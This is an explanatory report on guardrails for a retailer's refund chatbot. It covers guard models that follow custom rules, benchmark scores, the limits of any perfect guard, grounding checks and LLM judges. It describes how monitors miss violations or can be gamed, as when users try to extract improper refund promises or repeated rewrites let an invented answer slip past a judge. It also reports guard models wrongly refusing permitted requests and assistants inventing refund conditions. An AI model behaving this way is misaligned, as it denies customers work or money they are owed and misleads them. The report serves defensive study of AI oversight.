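| Content filters, with adjustable sensitivity | High sensitivity to insults and attempts to override instructions |
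| Denied topics | Legal advice |
| Word filters | Swear words, names of recalled products |
| Filters for sensitive information, by type or pattern | Card numbers, staff identity numbers |
| Checks on grounding and relevance | The current refund policy as the source |
| Message for blocked prompts and replies | "A colleague will answer this question" |

Customers can also apply these guardrails to models they host themselves. Amazon Q Business, another AWS product, has simpler controls. Administrators can block words and supply examples of messages that trigger a rule about a topic.

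R1 does not fit any of these settings well. Refunds cannot be a denied topic, because customers contact the assistant to discuss them. A grounding check comes closest, but it would need the day count as well as the policy. The retailer could rent the general checks and run its own guard model for R1 and R2. It must also decide what happens when a check finds a problem. AWS suggests adding a disclaimer or withholding the response, but a disclaimer under a false promise would only confuse the customer.

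### Cheap checks first

Reasoning models are slow enough for customers to notice. In Park and colleagues' test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model took about 0.7 seconds for a typical prompt and more than 2.4 seconds for one prompt in twenty. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to pick out relevant content, and sends only that content to its reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

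The retailer can start with ordinary code that uses the day count to choose which rule to check, since only R1 can apply after day 30 and only R2 can apply up to day 30. The trained classifier then picks out the 40,000 replies a month that state refund terms. The guard model checks each of these against one rule, so it makes 40,000 judgements a month instead of the 200,000 needed to check every reply against both rules.

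The code causes no misses as long as the order record is right, but the classifier can cause some. If it recognises 98% of the replies that break a rule, 980 of the month's 1,000 violations reach the guard model, which catches 90% of them, or 882. Misses rise from 100 to 118, which puts the retailer over its limit of 1 in 1,000. An early filter therefore needs very high recall, even if it lets through many irrelevant replies, because each of those adds only one more check.

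For a company of this size, the classifier may not be worth it. Beno measured Jev's cost at $0.46 per thousand requests, each covering 27 rules, so checking all 100,000 replies would cost about $46 a month. If a decision model were accurate enough on the retailer's own rules, the retailer would do better to check every reply and avoid the 18 extra misses. Filtering makes more sense for a platform with millions of posts a day.

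OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay by running its reasoning model alongside the product and stepping in if the model detects something unsafe. This would not help with refund promises, because the customer may read the promise before the model flags it.

### When rules conflict

Suppose the law entitles buyers of dangerous goods to a refund for six months, and a customer writes on day 40 that the kettle gives electric shocks. A reply that promises the refund breaks R1, and one that refuses it breaks R2. The retailer needs to rank its rules, with legal duties first, then its limits on payments, then its own refund terms. OpenAI likewise advises policy writers to specify which policy takes precedence when two conflict, and which violation is dominant when a text breaks several.

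An organisation can put the order of priority in the policy text or in the code that acts on the verdicts. Beno's system uses code: each rule carries an instruction to allow the action, block it or ask the user, and ordinary software combines the model's scores into a decision. Code applies the same order every time, but it can't fix a rule that is wrong. The retailer therefore adds an exception for dangerous goods to R1, which becomes version 4, and has its code send every report of a dangerous product to staff. Because of the exception, a refusal on day 40 can now break R2, so the code that runs before the guard model can no longer skip that rule after day 30.

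More rules also mean more false alarms. If ten rules each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable replies, and their errors are independent, 18% of acceptable replies trigger at least one rule. Jev's 30.6% false alarm rate in Beno's test built up this way, from 23 rules that averaged only 2.5% each. A rule that rarely catches a violation still adds false alarms, so the retailer should delete it unless the violation would do serious harm.

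### Changing a rule

The retailer should number and date each version of a rule, and log the number with every verdict. If a customer complains in March about a reply from January, staff can look up the wording that applied. Park and colleagues also recorded a hash of their policy file. A hash is a code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The log should also include the model's version, although this is not a complete safeguard. When Beno sent identical requests to two hosted models two weeks apart, the models' recall changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

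Park and colleagues wrote their policy using one set of labelled prompts, ran it on a second set of 435, sorted the errors by cause and added text to address them. One addition told the model to judge content by what it contains, even if the user describes it as a test. They planned to stop revising once two rounds in a row had each brought less than one percentage point of improvement. They then froze the policy and tested it once on 1,144 prompts they had set aside. To keep the test fair, they never put prompts from the same template in both the writing and the testing sets.

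The edits added ten lines and took about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent creating and labelling 2,000 prompts, which is most of the work for an organisation starting from nothing. The retailer can start smaller, with a golden set, a fixed collection of test cases with agreed answers. Two hundred replies, many of them borderline, would be enough to expose a badly worded rule, but not to measure a miss rate precisely.

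Each change also needs its own test cases, because a guard model may ignore the edit. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment on texts that broke a known rule. The researchers deleted only that rule from the policy, which made the texts acceptable, and ran the guard models again. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow custom policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first.

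To test version 4 of R1, the retailer can write pairs of cases that differ in one detail. A promise to refund a dangerous kettle on day 40 should now be labelled OK, while the same promise for a kettle in the wrong colour should still be labelled R1. The retailer can also run the old and new versions on last month's replies before the new one goes live. If the two versions label 300 replies differently, one person can read those 300 in five hours.

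## How reliably do guard models follow rules written by their users?

The retailer's calculations assume that its guard model catches 90% of the replies that break a rule and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Nobody has measured those rates, and published tests suggest that they depend heavily on the policy. Guard models do badly on long policies whose rules interact, and much better on narrow, carefully written and tested ones.

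### DynaGuard and its test

In 2025, Hoover and colleagues at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One built DynaGuard, a guard model that reads a user's policy. They also built DynaBench, the dataset used to train and test it. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, including "Do not give discounts" and a 60-day limit on returns. They expanded these to 5,000 with the help of language models, then removed the ambiguous ones. They combined the rules into 40,000 policies, most of them short, and had language models write conversations in which an assistant follows or breaks the rules. In some conversations, the user tries to trick the assistant.

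GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules best. DynaGuard's task is harder, because it must determine whether the assistant broke any part of the whole policy. Three people checked 743 of the more difficult training conversations and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

The test set has 543 conversations based on handwritten scenarios. The policies have a median of ten rules, none of which appears in the training data. In one scenario, a gym's assistant must not reveal when members train. A user asks for morning appointments if a certain member has a session on 15 August, and for afternoon ones otherwise. The assistant offers 9am and 10am, which reveals that the member has a session that day without mentioning them.

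The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a guard that misses most violations scores badly even if everything it flags is a violation. The retailer's guard model, with 90% recall and 31% precision, has an F1 of 46. On a test with equal numbers of violations and acceptable replies, the same guard would score 94.

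The best version of DynaGuard scored 73.1, slightly above GPT-4o-mini (70.1) and far above LlamaGuard3 (13.1). LlamaGuard3 has fixed categories, to which Hoover and colleagues had added one called "Policy Violations" that contained the whole policy. Training data probably explains much of the gap. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.7 to only 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data, but to 75.4 after training on DynaBench.

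Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, ran newer models on the same test, in which 267 conversations contain a violation and 276 do not. Their figures for precision and recall work out at these counts:

| Model | Violations caught (of 267) | Acceptable conversations flagged (of 276) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, general-purpose | 200 | 25 | 81.3 |
| Jev 1.13, a decision model | 192 | 14 | 81.2 |
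| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, general-purpose | 217 | 54 | 80.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 184 | 25 | 77.3 |
| AdaGuard-8B, the team's own guard model | 200 | 59 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fixed categories | 6 | 0 | 4.4 |

A guard that flagged every conversation would score 66, so 81 is less impressive than it sounds. At DynaGuard-8B's error rates, the retailer would miss 311 of its 1,000 violations each month and flag about 9,000 acceptable replies. The retailer's replies should be easier to judge than the test conversations, which Hoover and colleagues designed to be difficult. AI companies have also released stronger models since Feng and colleagues published their results in September 2026.

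A guard model's high score on its maker's own test may not carry over to other policies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of about 92 for the model of the same name on an e-commerce test with newly added rules, but Feng and colleagues measured 30.3 for it on DynaBench. Feng and colleagues' own model, AdaGuard-8B, scored 88.7 on the test they built and 76.0 on DynaBench.

DynaGuard-8B's error rate varied widely with the kind of rule. It was wrong in 73% of the test conversations that depend on factual knowledge, 61% of those with rules of several clauses and 53% of those that require counting, but only 1.4% of those with industry-specific rules. These figures are rough, because the 16 groups average only 34 conversations each. Still, they support the retailer's decision to calculate the day count in ordinary code. Version 4 of R1 now has several clauses, because it makes an exception for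 dangerous goods and treats missing dates as a special case. The retailer could simplify it by having the code catch missing dates too.

### Policies with exceptions

In DynaBench, a guard model only has to decide whether the assistant broke any rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which ByteDance and the University of Melbourne released in June 2026, requires the model to name every broken rule and no others. The test has 1,000 conversations in ten domains, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named exactly the right rules.

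| Level | Policy | Average number of rules | Best model | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Independent rules | 16 | 58.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| L1 | Adds exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% (GPT-5.5) | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| L2 | Similar structure, rewritten in invented terms | 33 | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.2% | 8.0% |

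The "best model" column covers models that read the whole policy at once. The scores exclude cases a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5.

This standard is far stricter than the retailer needs. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's score of 54.0% at L0 would correspond to about 96% accuracy on each of the 16 rules. Its 35.3% at L1 would also correspond to about 96%, over 29 rules, so the drop may come mostly from the longer policies. The same calculation gives 94% at L2. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, it gives 94% at L0 but only 87% at L1, which suggests that exceptions themselves reduce this model's accuracy.

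At L0, models often react to a keyword without checking who makes the claim or whether the sentence denies it. Such a model might flag "Some shops refund after 40 days, but we don't." At L1, models apply exceptions too readily because of one phrase. A customer who calls a kettle "shockingly bad" might trigger the retailer's exception for dangerous goods. At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes marked a condition itself as broken instead of using it to judge another rule.

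Checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score at L1 from 2.0% to 42.3%. Zhang and colleagues also organised the relevant parts of the policy around each rule, which probably accounts for part of this gain. The retailer already does both, since it checks R1 and R2 in separate requests and writes each exception into the rule it affects. More reasoning also helps with complicated policies. GPT-5.5 did much better at L2 on its highest reasoning setting than on its lowest, but hardly better at L0.

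Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels used to score the models. Three language models voted on each label, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels a little over 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so the scores cannot show whether a trained employee would do better.

### Whether the model uses the policy

A guard model can reach the right verdict without using the policy if it recognises content that its training marked as harmful. In the tests for *SingGuard* (2026), the best model was right in 74% of cases overall, but in only 57% of cases where a new rule forbade something normally acceptable. R1 is such a rule, since promising a refund is usually good service.

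DynaGuard-8B mostly failed the rule-removal test. *LPG*, a paper from Johns Hopkins University, also tested the model with the rules in a different order. This should make no difference, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Any organisation can repeat this simple test on its own policy before it relies on a guard model.

Guard models apply a policy more consistently when they write out their reasoning first, but this makes them slower. Qwen3-4B took about 0.2 seconds per case when it answered directly and 8.4 seconds when it reasoned first. Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), published in May 2026, is designed to keep most of the benefit without the delay.

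A larger model wrote out its reasoning for about 40,000 training examples, covering what the user wanted, which rules applied and what the verdict should be. LPG learned to replace the first two parts with ten "latent tokens". A language model normally chooses a word at each step and uses it as the next input. LPG instead feeds back the numbers from its last internal layer, four times for the user's intent and six for the rules. It then writes a short verdict that lists any broken rules by number. In training, its internal state at the start of the verdict had to match that of a model that had written out the reasoning. Without this requirement, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

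LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.9 on two tests. It took 0.75 seconds per case, about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Its F1 was 96.9 on the test with a single rule per case, but 58.8 on the other, a version of DynaBench in which the team had shuffled some policies and removed the broken rules from others. DynaGuard-8B scored only slightly lower on that version, at 56.6, and on the original DynaBench the smaller DynaGuard-4B beat LPG by 69.9 to 61.3. The drawback of LPG's speed is that the retailer's staff would see which rule a reply had broken but could not read the reasoning.

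### Narrow policies and formal ones

Results are much better for one narrow policy. In the larger of two final tests by Park and colleagues, their finished policy for coding agents stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. Replacing it with a one-line version on the same guard model cut accuracy by 32 points, to 64.6%. At the finished policy's rates, the retailer would miss 35 violations a month, well within its limit of 100, and hold back about 2,970 good replies. But the team wrote the test prompts itself, and real customers may be less predictable.

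A guard model that applies plain-language rules well may still misapply formal ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models respect permissions. In one part, each model judged the same action with and without valid permission, much as an employee's authority to issue refunds might be current or revoked. gpt-oss-safeguard got all 160 cases right. In the other part, which used policies written for access-control software, it wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, including an employee's request to see an expense claim she had submitted.

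Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, got 99.1% of all the formal cases right. When Jing and colleagues required both models to approve each request, they prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests, so adding a second guard does not necessarily improve results. For rules in this form, the access-control software is probably a better choice than either model, because it had computed the correct answers.

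### Why some policies have no perfect guard

Better training can reduce these errors, but for some policies no engineering can remove them all. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove this using standard results from the theory of computation. They treat a policy as the set of all forbidden texts, and a guard as any program that answers "block" or "pass" for every text. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always work out, in a finite time, whether a given text is forbidden. If a model can produce every possible text, a guard that makes no errors exists only when the policy is decidable. The proof has four steps:

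1. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the guard can run that algorithm and will never be wrong.
2. Now suppose that someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. The guard may need the prompt as well, so they try one combination of prompt and random choices after another until the model produces the text. The search must end, because the model can produce any text.
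3. They give the prompt and the text to the guard, and its verdict is correct. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy.
4. So if no algorithm can decide the policy, there is no perfect guard. Nor can a guard be wrong about only a finite number of texts, because a programmer could then store the corrections in a table and have a perfect guard.

It follows that, under an undecidable policy, any guard that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

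A rule against all false statements is undecidable because it covers arithmetic, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can sort every statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers into true and false. The effect of a text is also undecidable if the text is a program. For example, a program might run a calculation and delete the customer database only if the calculation ends. An algorithm that could always predict such deletions could also predict whether any calculation ends, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s to be impossible. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, and they do not claim to have proved anything about persuading people.

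None of this makes the retailer's rules undecidable. Software can compare a stated refund window with the number in the policy. The problem with R1 is that the phrase "any wording that would lead a customer to expect money" does not define a precise set of texts. Real chatbots also have a maximum reply length, so the number of possible replies is finite, and a perfect guard could in principle be a huge table that lists the verdict for each reply. If a policy is undecidable, however, no single method can produce the correct table for every maximum length.

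Software can still enforce a rule exactly if the rule forbids actions that the software can detect and stop. No guard can always predict from a program's text whether the program will delete the database, but a monitor can block the deletion when the program attempts it. The organisation has to list the forbidden actions, and the monitor must be able to detect and stop every action. The retailer's block on payments above $200 works this way. Sending a reply is also an action, but a monitor that must first decide whether the reply is true has the same problem as a guard that must predict what a program will do.

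### Tolerated error rates

The theorem concerns how many texts a guard gets wrong, but an organisation cares how often those texts come up. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still make fewer than one error in a million replies. Amer and colleagues show that a very low average error is possible under any pattern of use. For example, suppose a finite set of texts covers 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in this set never lets a violation through, and it wrongly blocks at most one reply in 1,000. They prove only that such a guard exists, and for an undecidable policy no general method can build one for every such set.

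They advise against requirements that a system must "never" produce something defined by its meaning or effect. The organisation should instead state what error rate it tolerates, under what pattern of use and against what kind of attacker, and decide who reviews the errors. This advice is sensible even for a decidable policy, because current guards are far from perfect.

The retailer's limit of 1 wrong reply in 1,000 doesn't account for people who deliberately try to cause wrong replies. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 goes to someone trying to extract an improper refund promise, half of these attempts succeed, and each success costs $80. The retailer would lose $4,000 a month from 50 wrong replies, half the number its limit allows. It could add a second limit, such as allowing no more than 2 of 200 monthly attempts by its own testers to succeed.

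Amer and colleagues also warn that extra blocking can cause harm. A strict guard might block a reply that tells a customer to unplug a dangerous kettle.

### Are guardrails too general?

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), that guardrails catch obvious faults but are not a full risk strategy. They warn that a company that relies on guardrails alone "may just be managing appearances." Most guardrails, they say, use cheap, fast methods such as word filters because they have to run every time a system is used. These methods can miss plausible but wrong financial advice, requests for confidential information and discrimination, because all of these can occur without a banned word.

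All three work for LuminosAI, which sells continuous legal testing of AI systems and so competes for the same budgets. Their commercial interest does not make them wrong, but the article does not measure how often guardrails fail or how much more their own approach would find.

Their description fits general filters better than it fits a guard model that reads the retailer's own refund rules. But the results on DynaBench and SafePyramid support their conclusion, because guards that read custom rules still miss many violations. Burt and colleagues are also right about discrimination, which a check on one reply can rarely detect. Testing and monitoring can find patterns of discrimination, but they cannot replace a check that runs before the customer sees the reply. If a monthly test shows that the retailer's assistant has been promising refunds on day 40, customers have already received those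 promises.

Burt and colleagues suggest that legal teams ask their engineers which risks the guardrails do not cover, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. In the retailer's case, neither R1 nor R2 covers the risk that the assistant asks a customer for confidential information it doesn't need.

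## How are invented answers detected before they reach anyone?

R1 and R2 would probably both pass a reply that correctly offers a refund but invents a condition for it. Suppose a customer asks on day 12 how to return an $80 kettle, and the assistant writes: "You can return it for a full refund within 30 days of delivery, as long as you send us a photo within 7 days." The refund policy doesn't require a photo. A customer who reads the reply a week late may not claim a refund the retailer owes them.

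Models invent such details even when given the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara in which models summarised a supplied text. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

### Unsupported and untrue

An answer can depart from the source the model was given, or it can be false about the world. A model may be much better at avoiding one fault than the other. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% for answers based on a supplied document but only 30.6% for factual questions it had to answer from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and 76.4% respectively.

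*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content that contradicts the source from content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A 60-day refund window would contradict the retailer's policy, while the photo deadline adds to it. To catch the deadline, a check has to establish that nothing in the policy supports it.

This is still easier than checking whether a statement is true, because the policy is a fixed text that the retailer wrote. For a statement about the world, someone has to decide which sources count as evidence and the date on which it must be true. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fact-checker's score depends on both decisions and on which questions the claims answer. All six models tested were less accurate on claims that directly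 answered the user's question than on supplementary ones.

An answer can match its source perfectly and still be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes answers that agree with the web pages they cite but rest on disinformation. A reply based on last year's refund policy would likewise pass a grounding check.

### A grounding check, step by step

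The check starts by splitting the reply into separate claims. Whole sentences are too large a unit because a source may support only part of one, as *Wyvern* (2026) points out. The assistant's sentence about the kettle contains three claims. For each of them, the check looks for the closest passage in the policy, and a model then estimates how likely it is that the passage supports the claim. The scores here are invented:

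| Claim | Closest passage in the policy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle for a full refund | "We refund the full price of household goods" | 0.97 |
| The window is 30 days from delivery | "You have 30 days from the day of delivery" | 0.99 |
| The customer must send a photo within 7 days | "Please use the original box if you can" | 0.04 |

Finding the passage that supports a claim is easy in a one-page policy, because the model can read all of it. A long manual has to be searched, and if the search misses the passage, a correct claim looks invented.

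The scoring model's instructions also need to define what counts as support. *RankJudge* (2026) tells the model to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences, reject invented details, and skip claims that something is absent unless the document directly contradicts them. If a retailer copied these instructions and its policy didn't mention fees, the model would skip the claim "There's no return fee", although a customer would take it as a promise.

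Last, the check combines the scores. The two correct claims raise the average to 0.67, so the answer would pass a cut-off of 0.5 despite the invented claim. If the check used the lowest score, 0.04, the answer would fail at almost any cut-off the retailer might choose. Cheng and colleagues follow the stricter approach, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

A model can satisfy even the strict rule with a vague answer such as "Refunds depend on several factors", which contradicts nothing but doesn't help the user. Cheng and colleagues therefore also check whether the answer deals with the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't.

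### How often grounding checks are right

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they approve and the share of unsupported claims they catch, so guessing scores 50. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company Genstrata makes a checker that combines three models, report that it scores 79.5. This matches the best average on the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026, achieved by a single model called nimble-v4-max.

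Two of the three models, used alone, each approved about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. Each therefore wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported claims. If these errors are independent, a reply with three supported claims has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

The retailer can expect better results than this, because its policy is short. The leading single models did worst on summaries of full-length news articles and on answers to experts' questions, while Genstrata's checker scored 90.6 on the easiest of the eleven datasets. The checker also counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, its rate of wrongly rejecting supported claims was 2.7 percentage points lower than that of the strictest of its models, but its rate of catching unsupported ones was 2.0 points lower.

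Tests with planted errors can make a check look far better than it is. Chen and colleagues report that a detector trained on labelled examples reached an F1 of 99.6 on a dataset whose errors came from a model told to hallucinate. Such detectors scored only 66 to 69 on errors that models had made without being told to. The retailer should therefore collect real mistakes its assistant has made, as well as writing test errors of its own.

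### Semantic entropy

Some questions have no source to check the answer against. For example, a customer might ask whether a kettle will work on a caravan's power supply when the retailer's documents don't cover this. One way to estimate whether the model is guessing is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues published this method, called semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes that the method needs no correct answers to compare against.

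The check groups the answers by meaning. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "up to 1,500 watts" and "no more than 1.5 kilowatts" count as the same answer. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over all the groups. Suppose seven of ten answers say the kettle will work, two say it won't and one says it depends on the caravan. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30.

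Because the score measures disagreement, it is also 0 when the model makes the same mistake ten times. The method can find only confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that tend to change from one attempt to the next. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these are a subset of hallucinations. The method can also raise false alarms when a question has several good answers.

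Later work suggests that repeated errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small older model, LLaMA3-8B, gave ten identical answers in about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are unsure. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, grouped answers by meaning and found much higher rates. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose answers all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries.

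Pawar and colleagues also tested how well the score separates hallucinated answers from correct ones by measuring the chance that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On answers from GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy got between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets, so it was close to useless on most of them. A version that measures how similar the answers are, instead of sorting them into groups, did much better on two datasets, reaching 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques.

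The team also tested a score based on the probability the model assigns to each word or part of a word, which some providers supply with the text. This score ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. It can fail too, because a model may repeat an error and assign it a high probability each time. Each dataset had at most 200 questions, and no method performed best on every dataset.

The retailer has a source for refund terms and should use it. Semantic entropy makes more sense for product advice, but even there it multiplies the computation needed, because the model has to write ten answers to send one.

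### A second model as judge

A retailer can also ask another general-purpose model whether a reply follows from the policy. Chen and colleagues found that this approach is competitive with specialised detectors. It takes little work to set up, because the retailer only has to write the instructions.

Judges are far from reliable, though. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with human ratings of 320 long answers, of which 68 contained something unsupported. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 but also rejected 42 of the 252 good answers, while GPT-5 caught 46 but rejected 69 good ones. The judges agreed with people on 76% and 72% of the answers, yet a judge that approved everything would have agreed on 79%. A vendor's claim of "76% agreement with human experts" is therefore little evidence that its judge catches unsupported answers.

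Some of the errors are systematic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. This weakens a check for hallucinations, because the assistant states its invented photo deadline as confidently as the real refund window. Models also tend to rate their own output higher than other models', which is one reason Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies. The retailer can at least avoid using the assistant's own model to check its replies.

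Many judges favour long answers, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter ones, so a correction that helps one judge may make another worse. The order of the answers also influences judges that compare two, so *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. This applies only if the retailer has a judge choose between two drafts rather than pass or fail a single reply. The same paper suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, so that it doesn't have to invent a verdict.

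A judge may also give different verdicts when a test is repeated. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) repeated a grounding test with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, and between 10% and 14% of the verdicts changed. If the retailer's judge were that unstable, a customer could ask a question and get an answer one day, then ask it again the next day and be referred to staff.

### Checking an answer with formal logic

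Refund policies consist largely of if-then rules. Once someone has translated these rules into a formal language, software can reason about them exactly. In August 2025, AWS made a service that does this, Automated Reasoning checks, generally available. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS says the service provides "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules.

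*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. Before launch, a language model turns the policy into variables and rules, which staff can inspect and correct. The retailer's policy might have one variable for the number of days since delivery, another for whether the customer can have a refund, and a rule that the customer cannot have a refund after 30 days. When the assistant drafts a reply, three language models separately translate the question and the reply into these variables, and by default all three translations have to agree. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, then tests the reply against the rules.

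If a customer writes on day 40 and the assistant promises a refund, the solver finds a contradiction and the reply is invalid. If nobody has mentioned the delivery date, the same promise is true in some circumstances and false in others. The service then returns an example of each, which the assistant can use to add the missing condition.

The photo deadline could get through. The policy doesn't mention photos, so the retailer's rules have no variable for them, and the models may be unable to translate that part of the reply. The solver would then approve the rest. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, a "valid" result covers only the claims the models translated, and the service lists the others separately. Software that reads only the verdict would send the kettle reply with the deadline in it. A grounding check is better at catching such inventions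 because it treats missing support as a failure.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* illustrates the same limit with a student who plans to hand in homework late using a fake doctor's note. The check may approve the plan if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service works only in English. AWS advises against using it for ambiguous situations or subjective decisions, and it could not determine, for example, whether a refusal was rude.

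An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, running each three times. They compared it with judges and two older checks: SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers, and MiniCheck, a small model trained to check grounding.

| Check | Misses, of 558 decisions on faulty answers | False alarms, of 1,131 decisions on valid answers |
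|---|---|---|
| AWS's logic check | 10 (1.8%) | 962 (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35 (6.3%) | 731 (65%) |
| The same judge with extended reasoning | 49 (8.8%) | 509 (45%) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 (21%) | 155 (14%) |
| MiniCheck | 195 (35%) | 177 (16%) |

The team's main figure for the logic check is 99.4% "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. A check that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the check's 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. At the rate in the table, the check would hold back about 84,000 of the retailer's 99,000 acceptable replies each month.

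Nobody had corrected the translated policies in this test, and correcting them helps. After several hours of work on Ryanair's refund policy, the share of valid answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and it no longer approved any faulty ones. But there were only 62 test cases, and the team had used some of them while making the corrections. The work also exposed problems in the policy itself. For example, it was unclear whether passengers on a flight delayed by five hours can claim a refund if they took the flight anyway. Resolving such questions before launch may help the retailer as much as the check does.

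Translation is the weakest step. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, notes that language models can turn one sentence into several formulas with different meanings. When experts judged translations of 20 security rules, choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases. The paper's method orders the candidate formulas from strict to lenient and has a model judge each step between neighbouring formulas. It was safe in all 20 cases, but the team found at least three unsafe results among another 152 rules.

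Speed is another obstacle, because the logic check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is tolerable in an email but slow in a chat. The retailer also has to make sure the check runs at all, because two of Amazon's interfaces let a request without the right tags through with no logic check or error message.

### What to do with a flagged reply

Amazon's logic check never blocks a reply, so the customer's software has to handle any that fail. If the policy contains the answer, the obvious response is to have the assistant try again, with the failed reply, the reason it failed and the relevant rule added to its instructions. When An and colleagues did this with the policies of six businesses, the share of answers that passed their logic check rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

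Each new attempt also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the check. In another experiment, the team let a model rewrite its answers up to ten times, including those to 14 questions that the documents could not answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7, used as the judge, eventually approved an answer to each of the 14, while the logic check approved an answer to one. Suppose a grounding check catches 67% of invented claims and the assistant invents a different deadline in each of three drafts. If the check's errors are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one draft passes. AWS recommends a limit of two to five rounds. The retailer would be wise to allow only one rewrite of a reply about refunds.

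Sometimes the reply is incomplete rather than wrong. "You can have a refund" becomes correct if the assistant adds "if it arrived in the last 30 days". If the answer depends on something only the customer knows, the assistant should ask. A general caveat or a link to a source suits low-stakes information that the customer can easily check, such as an estimated delivery date, but it is a poor fix for a claim that has already failed a check against the policy.

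Declining to answer makes sense when no source covers the question and a wrong answer could do harm, as with the caravan's power supply. If a refund depends on the answer and the rewrite has also failed, the reply should go to a person. For the kettle, the assistant would probably correct its answer on the second attempt by leaving out the photo.

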